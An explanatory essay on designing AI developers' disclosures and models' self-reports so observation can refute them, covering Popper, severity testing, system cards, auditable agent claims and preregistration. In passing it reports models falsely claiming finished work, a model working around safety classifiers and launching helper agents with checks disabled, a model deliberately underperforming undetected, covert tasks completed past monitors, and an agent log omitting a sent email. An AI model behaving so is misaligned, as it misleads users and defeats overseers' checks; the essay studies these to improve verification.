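# Designing AI self-reports and disclosures so that they can be falsified by observation

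## What makes a claim about an AI system falsifiable

Companies that develop AI models publish claims about what the models can do, how often they misbehave and how much danger they pose. Chatbots and coding agents also readily make claims about what they have just done, what they tend to do and how they regard their own situation. Customers, regulators and researchers act on both sorts of claim, usually without having seen the tests or records behind them.

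A falsifiable claim names in advance a possible observation that would show it to be false, so a doubter knows what to look for. Both true and false claims can be falsifiable.

### Developers and models as sources of claims

A disclosure is a statement that a developer publishes about its model or its own conduct. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, the AI company Anthropic wrote that its new models generate outputs "up to 30% faster" than the previous version.

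A self-report is a statement by a model about itself. For example, a model asked to repair a program might finish with the message that it ran the program's tests and all of them passed. The record of the run shows whether the tests ever ran. Such messages are false often enough that developers track them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

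Readers of a disclosure also need to know who did the measuring. Results are first-party if they come from the model's developer and third-party if they come from someone independent of it. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in that card, though outside groups, including METR, ran some. For other companies' models, it generally took figures from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. A single comparison table can therefore mix first-party results from several developers, who may have measured them differently.

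### From model cards to system cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, limits, risks and the tests behind those statements. It descends from the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers release each model with a record of one to two pages. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed more often on some groups of people than on others, and researchers had typically discovered this only after the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine sections, including basic details, intended use, metrics, data, ethical considerations and caveats, and it broke performance down by group.

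One of the two sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs. It gave four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals, all on a public collection of celebrity photographs. Anyone with the program could have recomputed those figures, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues wanted evaluation data to include public datasets. But they conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity. They thought any standard format was unlikely to prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term, and also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

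*MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, cites a 2024 analysis of a large number of model cards by Liang and colleagues. They found that quality varied widely and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

Model cards for the largest models have grown much longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, put its length at 319 pages. The September system card runs past 200, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of it, still uses the name "model card", so the two names overlap. A smile detector does one thing and has a handful of error rates, whereas the September card covers help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, treatment of vulnerable users, deception, the model's own welfare and many benchmark scores. Many of its statements are judgments that no reader can recompute from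 a public dataset, such as the assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is now "low rather than very low".

Developers sometimes find errors in their own cards. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from an older one. Two days after publishing the June card, it corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. An outsider with access to Fable 5 could have caught the second error by running the test at both settings, but catching the first required a record of which model had produced the quotation.

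### What a claim rules out

The idea that a serious claim must be open to refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he separated how someone arrives at an idea from how others can test it, and considered only the second a matter of logic. A developer's claim can therefore be tested even if the developer has a commercial motive for making it.

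Popper's central observation was that a scientific theory rules some things out. *Karl Popper*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that "all As are X" is equivalent to "no A is not-X", so a single A that is not X refutes it. For example, the claim that a model refuses every request for instructions to make a nerve agent rules out any transcript in which the model complies. One such transcript would refute the claim, but even a million refusals would not prove it, because someone may yet find a wording that gets the model to comply.

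Popper contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted a particular shift in the apparent position of stars near the sun, with psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save the child. Psychoanalysts could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither act could count against their theory. To prevent this, Popper held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

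Some judgments in system cards come without criteria for what would show them to be wrong. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold applies to models that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. In the November card, several measures had risen, but the company again judged the model to be below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, a reader who disputes the judgment has no way to refute it.

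Small words also affect how much a claim rules out. Read literally, "up to 30% faster" rules out only a gain of more than 30%, so a gain of zero is consistent with it. A more generous reading is that the gain reaches 30% under some conditions. Popper considered such existence claims unfalsifiable, because failing to find something in one place does not rule it out elsewhere. "At least 20% faster at the median, over these 500 prompts" would be falsifiable. So is the price in the same announcement, $8 per million input tokens, which one invoice could refute.

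Refutation is less certain in practice than in logic because the evidence can be faulty. A transcript may be forged, come from a different model, or reflect a broken tool. Popper accepted this, and held that testing stops when investigators agree to accept a "basic statement," a report of a particular event at a particular place and time that others can check. For an AI system, the equivalent is a report that a specific version of the model, given a specific prompt and settings, produced a specific reply.

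A developer can also blame an unwelcome result on the test, and sometimes the developer is right. Popper held that such a defense is fair only if it yields new predictions that could fail. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. They used this hypothesis to work out where to look, and they found Neptune. In the September card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. By Popper's rule, that explanation is fair if it leads to a test on real participants with a stated threshold. It would be an evasion if the company would have accepted a low score on the same test as reassuring.

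### When passing a test counts as evidence

A claim may be true and yet untestable. If a developer states that a model it deleted in 2024 would have scored 60% on a benchmark written in 2026, nobody can run the model to check. Other claims are testable but have not been tested. For example, a developer might write that its model answers tax questions as accurately in Welsh as in English, which anyone with an account and a set of questions could check. Claims of a third kind, which are more misleading, have passed a test so weak that they would probably have passed even if they were false.

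The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around this last problem. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), she says a claim passes a severe test if the test would probably have found evidence against the claim were it false. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives Mayo and Aris Spanos's formal version, which has two conditions. The data must agree with the hypothesis H, and if H were false, the test would with very high probability have produced a result that agrees less well with H.

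An example shows what the second condition requires. Suppose a developer claims that its model falsely reports finished work in at most 5% of tasks, then tests ten tasks and finds no false reports. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of this result would still be 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it is only weak evidence for the claim. With 100 tasks and no false reports, the chance would be below one in 30,000, so that result would be strong evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

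Selective reporting can make a test much weaker than it appears. If the developer ran the ten-task test five times and published only the best run, the chance of a clean published result at a true failure rate of 10% would rise from 35% to about 88%, and the published data would look the same. Mayo argues that data dredging and cherry-picking in general raise the probability of an erroneous conclusion. A disclosure therefore needs to state how many times the test was run, even if the developer acted in good faith. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) argues that "sincerely trying" to find flaws, as Popper asked, is not enough, because others must be able to ascertain how well the trying would have worked.

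*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity does not converge as data accumulate unless the threshold for passing changes with the sample size. Severity also needs to be paired with Popper's concern for a claim's content, because a developer could severely test "at most 50% of tasks" with a few dozen trials and customers would learn almost nothing useful.

Self-reports about inner states have difficulty meeting the severity requirement. In automated interviews, Mythos 5.1 gave mildly positive and highly consistent accounts of its circumstances, but the concern it expressed most often was that it might be answering positively only because it was trained to. If training would produce the same positive answer whatever the facts, asking the model cannot show that the report is false. Asking again adds no evidence, because a trained answer would also be consistent.

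### "Never", "none found" and "at most 5%"

One counterexample refutes a general claim, but no number of confirming cases proves it, so developers tend to report what their searches found instead. Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1" (a jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets past a model's safeguards). If someone later found one, the claim "no such jailbreak exists" would be refuted, but Anthropic's sentence would still be true. The wording is honest, but its value as evidence depends on the search, so a reader needs to know how many people looked, for how long, and whether they would have found such a jailbreak if it existed.

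A single bad case can't refute a claim about a rate. If a model falsely reports finished work in 5% of tasks, 100 tasks will contain five false reports on average, but about 3% of such samples will contain ten or more by chance. Strictly, no finite sample contradicts "at most 5%". Popper saw the same difficulty in every statement of probability. In practice, the parties agree before looking at the results to treat sufficiently improbable ones as refutations. They might agree, for example, that ten or more false reports in 100 tasks refute the claim. That rule would wrongly reject the claim about 3% of the time for a model whose true rate is exactly 5%. It would catch a model with a true rate of 15% about 94% of the time, but it would miss a model with a rate of 10%, twice the claimed maximum, about 45% of the time.

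Testing claims about very small rates requires very large samples. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Someone with the records could check this figure by counting, but testing it as a prediction about future use requires statistics. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, a sample of 30,000 completions would show no cases about 5% of the time. The figure also covers only what the monitoring caught, so the true rate is higher by whatever it missed.

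### Verifiable claims in AI governance

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), written by 59 authors from universities, companies and nonprofit groups, brought the phrase "verifiable claims" into AI governance in April 2020. By then, more than 80 organizations had issued principles for ethical AI. These principles were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following its own, which fed accusations of "ethics washing". The paper draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology that surround it, and the manufacturer's publicity adds little to that trust.

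Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments. They complained that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with the information available to the public. The typical claims they listed range from "we will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor with access could catch a breach of the data protocols, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise about society's interests.

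They proposed ten mechanisms under three headings:

- **Institutions:** audits by third parties, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for people who report bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails that record how a system was built and used, interpretability research into how models work inside, and privacy-preserving machine learning.
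- **Hardware:** secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing resources for academics, who otherwise could not reproduce industry's results.

Most of these give people access, records or incentives to check claims. The paper says they would probably not be enough, and that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that they used "verify" loosely, to mean showing that a claim is likely or unlikely to be true, which falls well short of mathematical proof. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for more in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), which held that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. It also discussed certification, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance.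 The burden of proof belongs with developers, because they have the records and the money. But full proof is possible only for particular facts, such as a price, a date or the score on one run. For a general claim about behavior, a certificate shows that the system met the criteria, and its value depends on how likely those criteria were to reveal that the claim was false.

Verifying a claim is different from making it falsifiable. An auditor who reruns a developer's 500 test prompts and gets the published score has verified the score. The developer's customers care about a wider claim, that the model will behave the same way on their prompts. To make that claim falsifiable, the developer has to state what result on new prompts would contradict it and let someone else choose the prompts.

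## Sort the claims by what could contradict them

Different kinds of claims take different evidence to contradict. One entry in a server log could contradict a statement about which web pages a company's crawler visits. Contradicting a statement about an error rate takes a large sample, and no single observation contradicts "the risk is low".

The table below sorts claims into eight types. Its examples come from two system cards published two days apart in September 2026: Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

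| Type of claim | Published sentence | What would contradict it | Who could observe that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 "scored a mean of 11.80 capability flags" on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test | A rerun under the same settings with a clearly different mean | Anyone with the benchmark's software and vetted access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Rate of a behavior | OpenAI: "On instruction hierarchy evaluations, Astra has now also saturated robustness at 99.99%" | Users overriding higher-priority instructions far more often than once in 10,000 tries, with the same attacks | OpenAI, or a tester to whom it gives the attacks |
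| Comparison between models | OpenAI: Astra "received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol" | A rerun of the same tasks, with the same monitor, in which the ratio is far from one half | OpenAI, or an assessor with access to its internal tasks |
| The model cannot do something | Anthropic: "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | A team using the model for weapons work that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | Vetted evaluators, mostly through harmless stand-in tasks |
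| A safeguard works | Anthropic: "our classifiers consistently fire across all tested cyber capability evaluations" | Fable 5.1 regularly completing tasks from one of those evaluations without a block | Any customer, where the evaluation is public |
| What the company did | Anthropic: "We do not access password-protected pages" | A server log that shows the company's crawler behind a login | Website operators |
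| Judgment | Anthropic: "the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment of our models remains low" | Nothing directly, only evidence against its premises | Depends on the premise |
| A model's statement about itself | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 "says it would not consent to training that shapes" its self-reports | Interviews in which it consents | Anyone who can interview the model |

The example of a model's statement about itself contains two claims. The first is Anthropic's claim that the model makes this statement, which anyone can check by asking the model. The second is the statement itself, which is about the model's preferences, and asking the model can't settle whether it is true.

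Claims of the same type can differ in who is able to check them. Website operators can catch a crawler that breaks its rules, but only Anthropic could have revealed the eleven-month lapse covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When the evidence needed to check a claim is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023. Eleven got 0% for protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those companies may have kept the promise, but they had published nothing that earned credit.

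An accurate comparison can still mislead if the test favors one model. OpenAI measured how often its models refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and Astra did better than its predecessors. Attacker models had written those prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do badly. Anyone who reran the same prompts would reproduce Astra's advantage. OpenAI also ran a fairer comparison, in which attackers adapted to each model's answers over several turns, and Astra again did better.

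### "Cannot" claims and elicitation

A claim that a model cannot do something covers every possible attempt, so one real success refutes it. In ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 software vulnerabilities, a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and read a secret. Models sometimes get in through a different flaw, so an AI judge checks each success. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested was also the judge. Anyone who uses such a success to refute a "cannot" claim should have a person or a different model check it.

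Failures are harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, and a failure caused by weak elicitation looks just like one caused by inability.

Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench show the effect on a small scale. The benchmark covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, a model can earn up to 16 flags, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Mythos 5.1 had 300 turns per attempt and averaged 11.80 flags. In a second set of runs, the test software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. The average rose to 12.61, so some of what looked like inability in the first set was the model giving up.

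Refusals can also look like inability. For much of its biology testing, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, because refusals would have lowered the scores. But the company suspected that this version was somewhat weaker at science than the released model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the results. A capable model might even fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. A low score from such a model supports a "cannot" claim only if separate evidence shows that the model was trying.

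The user's skill matters too. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with weapons scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their expertise to ask questions that drew out useful answers.

In another exercise, five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is the card's most direct evidence on whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, and it suggests that a model can. It does not contradict Anthropic's verdict on CB-2, which concerns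 world-leading specialists and rests on other weaknesses of the model, such as a lack of original ideas. Anthropic had set numerical thresholds for its automated biology tests, but it did not name any result of this exercise that would have changed its verdict.

A "cannot" claim therefore needs a description of the effort behind it, including which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were off, what tools and computing it had, and how many attempts it got. The description should also cover how skilled the testers were and how long they spent improving their prompts. Reporting how much the last round of effort raised the score also helps, because if the score was still climbing when the testers stopped, they had not found the model's limit. For CB-2, Anthropic could predict that no expert who spends 40 hours with the unrestricted model will rate its help at 4, the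 level of a world-leading expert. Another expert with the same access could then disprove the prediction by giving that rating.

OpenAI uses something like this form for multi-turn jailbreaks. It reports Astra's resistance as a function of n, the number of attempts an attacker gets, and counts the model as successful only if it resists all n. Results can depend heavily on the number of attempts. For malicious instructions hidden in outside content, OpenAI reports that Astra has a success rate of 99.79% per query. If attempts were independent, a model with that rate would withstand 100 attempts in a row about 81% of the time and 1,000 in a row about 12% of the time.

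### Breaking down "the risk is low"

Nobody can observe that a risk is low. A model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year would still have a 95% chance of getting through the year without one. Labels such as "low" and "very low" also don't stand for numbers. Anthropic had to correct the summary of its June system card, which gave the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and no test of the model could have exposed the error. In August the company raised its rating to "low", citing its uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

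Such a judgment becomes testable once someone lists its measurable premises and says what would contradict each. In September, for example, Anthropic judged that the risk from automated AI research was low. A model crosses the company's threshold if it could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic judged that neither was true.

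The premise about speed was that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Outsiders cannot determine whether this is true. Internal records that showed a doubling would contradict it, but Anthropic left many of its measures out of the public version of its risk report. It did publish an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 160.73. The 95% intervals are about ten points wide, so the index cannot show whether one model is better than the other.

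Scores on an internal test called CoBench support the premise about replacing researchers. A model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% to 62.8% from the August report. A score above 85% would remove this support for the judgment, but it would not prove that a model could replace researchers, who do much more than diagnose faults.

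Elicitation also matters here. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, yet Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggested that running shorter investigations may have lowered its score, but doubted that the effect was large.

Anthropic gave the most weight to its vaguest premise, that in daily use the model "does not seem close" to replacing its researchers. The company listed typical faults, such as stating guesses as facts, but quoted no examples and did not say how rare the faults would have to become. To make the premise testable, it could give 50 randomly chosen research tasks to both the model and a staff member, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing who produced them. The premise would fail if the model did at least as well as the staff member on more than an agreed number of tasks.

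METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had objected to a similar premise in Anthropic's February risk report. That report rated the risk as very low on the grounds that the model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this premise rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR found the conclusion inadequately supported. For the September card, METR spent ten working days testing Mythos 5.1 and found it below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgment. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

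Even if all these premises hold, concluding "low" also requires inferring "little harm will follow" from "the model cannot automate research". Readers can criticize that inference but cannot test it by measurement.

Some claims come with measurements but no stated result that would contradict them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic's August report splits the risk of misalignment into several terms, most of them backed by a numbered claim. The most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had completed covert tasks undetected in up to 22% of attempts on a test called LinuxArena. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% against the weaker monitor used at the time. Anthropic concluded that the claim was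 not significantly weaker. That may be right, but Anthropic had not said what rate would disprove the claim, so no increase could contradict it.

### How published documents fare

*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, ICML 2026) rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. These ratings concern the published evidence, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true.

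The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. The study therefore does not show what share of the claims in leading companies' system cards is well supported. That share could be higher, because those cards describe far more tests than a typical model card, or lower, because they also contain more judgments and more results from private tests.

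The best evidence for comparisons between models comes from technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 such reports. Only 8 had rerun the rival models under one evaluation setup, while 22 had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. A claimed lead over a copied score may come from a difference in testing. Only 8 of the 40 included any third-party evaluation.

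A claim that a new component improved a model is also a comparison between the model with the component and the same model without it. Türkoğlu counted 73 claims to a new design or training method, and only 19 came with such a controlled comparison. Language models coded the survey, and no human has yet checked their work, though the two main coders agreed well when coding reruns, copied scores and third-party evaluation. The reports date from 2020 to 2026, with only two from 2026.

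There is less evidence about the leading companies' own documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's June card. Some depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public version of the model does not offer. Simula also found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covered 101,843 results for 5,816 models, found that gaps in reporting are common elsewhere too.

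In *From Claim to Check*, also presented at ICML in 2026, Chaudhury asked whether readers could validate 61 claims using only what 12 model developers had released alongside them. Only 21% passed, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way even if the claims were a random sample. The main faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what a checker would need. Access can be costly or risky to grant, but a developer can fix the wording and the test description before running the test.

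## Write the claim and its test before measuring

A developer that wants its claim to be refutable has to write the claim and choose the test before it sees any results, because afterwards it can always find a wording that fits them. If, in seven out of 100 tasks, a model falsely reported that it had finished the work, its developer could truthfully write that this happened "in fewer than 10% of tasks". The test could not have contradicted that claim, because the developer chose the 10% limit after counting.

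### What an auditable claim specifies

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists what a claim about an AI agent has to settle in advance. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending email or editing files. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies:

- the policy that the agent must follow, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
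- the records that would settle the claim, which a checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it fails before anyone checks the logs. Zhao adapted the definition from auditing, where a practitioner first asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained. It matters who writes the record because an agent that keeps the only record of its actions can leave some of them out.

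The decision rule gives one of three verdicts. A claim that every action followed a policy is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in scope broke it. The claim is supported if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Some violations are omissions, such as a missing approval. To establish that an approval was never given, the auditor needs a record that would have contained it and that is complete for the period in question.

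### The email-approval case

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarizes a folder of documents and emails documents to people. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". That sentence gives no dates, policy version or records, and it leaves open whether a click in the agent's chat window counts as approval.

Zhao's version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email goes out. The grant is a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The agent logs its own actions, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through logs the deliveries.

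The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but it doesn't record emails, so it can't show whether those sent in March complied with P-7. For one email, all three logs are consistent. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. This shows that one email complied, but the claim covers every email.

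On March 6, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. A user had confirmed the email in the chat window, and the agent logged the confirmation. However, the authorization server's log contains no grant for this email, and that log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved one. This contradicts the claim, even if every other email complied and other records are missing. Later discoveries cannot reverse this finding, because the gateway recorded the email going out and a complete log would contain any grant. The finding does not show that the user never meant to send the email, or that anyone broke the law.

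For another email, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao gives a short proof that this email is undecidable. The surviving records could be exactly the same whether or not a person approved the email. A rule that uses only those records must give the same verdict in both cases, so either "complied" or "violated" would be wrong in one of them. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

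The same reasoning shows why supporting a claim takes more evidence than contradicting it. If the agent writes the only log, that log can never support the claim, because the agent could have left out a violation. A digital signature protects the entries in a log but cannot reveal an entry the agent never wrote. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software revealed all of them.

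Zhao has not tested the method on real claims, and the proofs assume that the independent systems record accurately. The method also gives a firm with something to hide a reason to lose its logs, because "undecidable" is a less embarrassing result than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim, but the writer of the claim can decide that in advance too.

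### From "honest" to "at most 5%"

The email claim covers every action in a month, and its auditor reads all the records. A claim about how often a model does something is usually tested on a sample, so its decision rule needs some statistics. Zhao's method doesn't cover sampling.

A developer might want to claim that "the model reports its work honestly". A testable version is "In at most 5% of runs of task set T, model version V reports finishing work that the log shows it did not do." Such a report is called an overclaim, and the developer needs a written definition of it that covers borderline cases. A model might write "all tests pass" after running half of them, or "the tests should pass" after running none. The developer could reasonably count the first message and not the second, but it has to decide before anyone reads a transcript. The test then compares the model's final message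 with a log of its actions, which the testing software writes and the model cannot edit.

The rule is that ten or more overclaims in 100 runs, each on a different task, contradict the claim. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the probability of exactly k overclaims is C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 100. Summing these probabilities for k from 10 to 100 gives 2.8%. This is the rule's false-alarm rate, the chance of contradicting a claim that is only just true. A threshold of nine would raise it to 6.3%.

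Power is the chance that the test detects a false claim. If the true rate is 10%, the same calculation with 0.10 in place of 0.05 gives a power of only about 55%. Lowering the threshold to nine would raise the power to 68% but cause more false alarms. A larger sample can raise power without increasing the false alarm rate. Each threshold in this table is the lowest that keeps that rate under 3%.

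| Runs | Overclaims that contradict the claim | False alarms if the true rate is 5% | Power if the true rate is 8% | Power if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 or more | 2.8% | 28% | 55% |
| 200 | 17 or more | 2.4% | 43% | 79% |
| 300 | 23 or more | 2.9% | 61% | 93% |

Even a test of 300 runs often fails to show that a model's claim is false when its true rate is 8%. A developer should therefore publish the test's statistical power along with the threshold, so that readers know how far the claim could be from the truth without the test detecting it.

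Failing to contradict a claim is not enough to support it, so support needs its own threshold. Nine overclaims in 100 runs would not contradict the 5% claim, although the observed rate is nearly twice the limit. In 300 runs, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would overclaim eight times or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a count that low is good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. A count from 9 to 22 leaves the claim undecided until someone does more runs. With these thresholds, the claim would be rated "supported" about 85% of the time for a model whose true rate is 2%. With 100 runs, that rating would require a count of zero or one, which the same model would achieve only about 40% of the time.

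Finding no overclaims in a test only puts an upper limit on how often the model overclaims. If a model overclaims in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance is 22%. Seeing none in 300 runs therefore rules out rates well above 1% but still allows a rate near 1%. As a rule of thumb, n runs without an overclaim rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

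### Repeated tasks and faulty graders

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Runs of the same task are not independent, because a task that leads a model to overclaim once will probably do so again.

Suppose the tester gets 100 runs by giving the model ten tasks ten times each. In the extreme case, the model always overclaims on some tasks and never on others. If it overclaims on 5% of all possible tasks, the claim is true. But the chance that the ten chosen tasks include at least one of these is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. One such task produces ten overclaims, so the false-alarm rate rises from 2.8% to 40%. Repetition can also make a model look better than it is. In the same extreme case, 300 clean runs on ten tasks amount to only ten observations, which are compatible with a true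 rate as high as 26%.

Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. The simplest remedy is to use each task once. If the tester repeats tasks to see how much the model varies, the analysis has to account for the repeats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published methods for this kind of problem. In *New Report*, NIST warns that common ways of analyzing benchmarks may misstate the uncertainty in a score. It used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can separate the sources of variation in scores and estimate how hard each test item is.

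Grader errors can also distort the result. If a grader catches every overclaim but wrongly flags 2% of honest reports, a model that overclaims in 5% of its reports will appear to do so in 6.9%. With 100 runs, the false-alarm rate would rise from 2.8% to about 15%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the shared advice of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends checking automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample. For a claim about overclaiming, the developer should do this check before the test and publish the grader's error rates.

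### Register the test

Registering a test means giving a dated copy of the claim and its decision rule, before the first run, to someone who can later produce it. A reader can then tell a prediction from an explanation the developer thought of afterwards. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require registration, though it is established in other fields. It also reports that researchers who have used registration found it could add stress and lengthen projects, but recommended it overall.

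Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, because expense used to discourage researchers from trying many versions of an experiment and keeping the best. That reply is sound. Cheap runs allow many more attempts, and publishing only the best of them can make a false claim look well supported, as in the ten-task example.

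A developer could also run the test in secret and register it only after seeing the result. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* is meant to limit this by requiring researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they piloted, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis, but this relies on their honesty. A better protection is to register a test for a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this in a study of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tested 14 existing models and then, on March 25, 2026, registered their full protocol and a rule for which future models would count. They ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, and a follow-up on five later models. Nobody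 outside the companies could have tuned the test to those models. A developer has access to its own models before release, so it would have to register the test before training ends or let an outsider write it.

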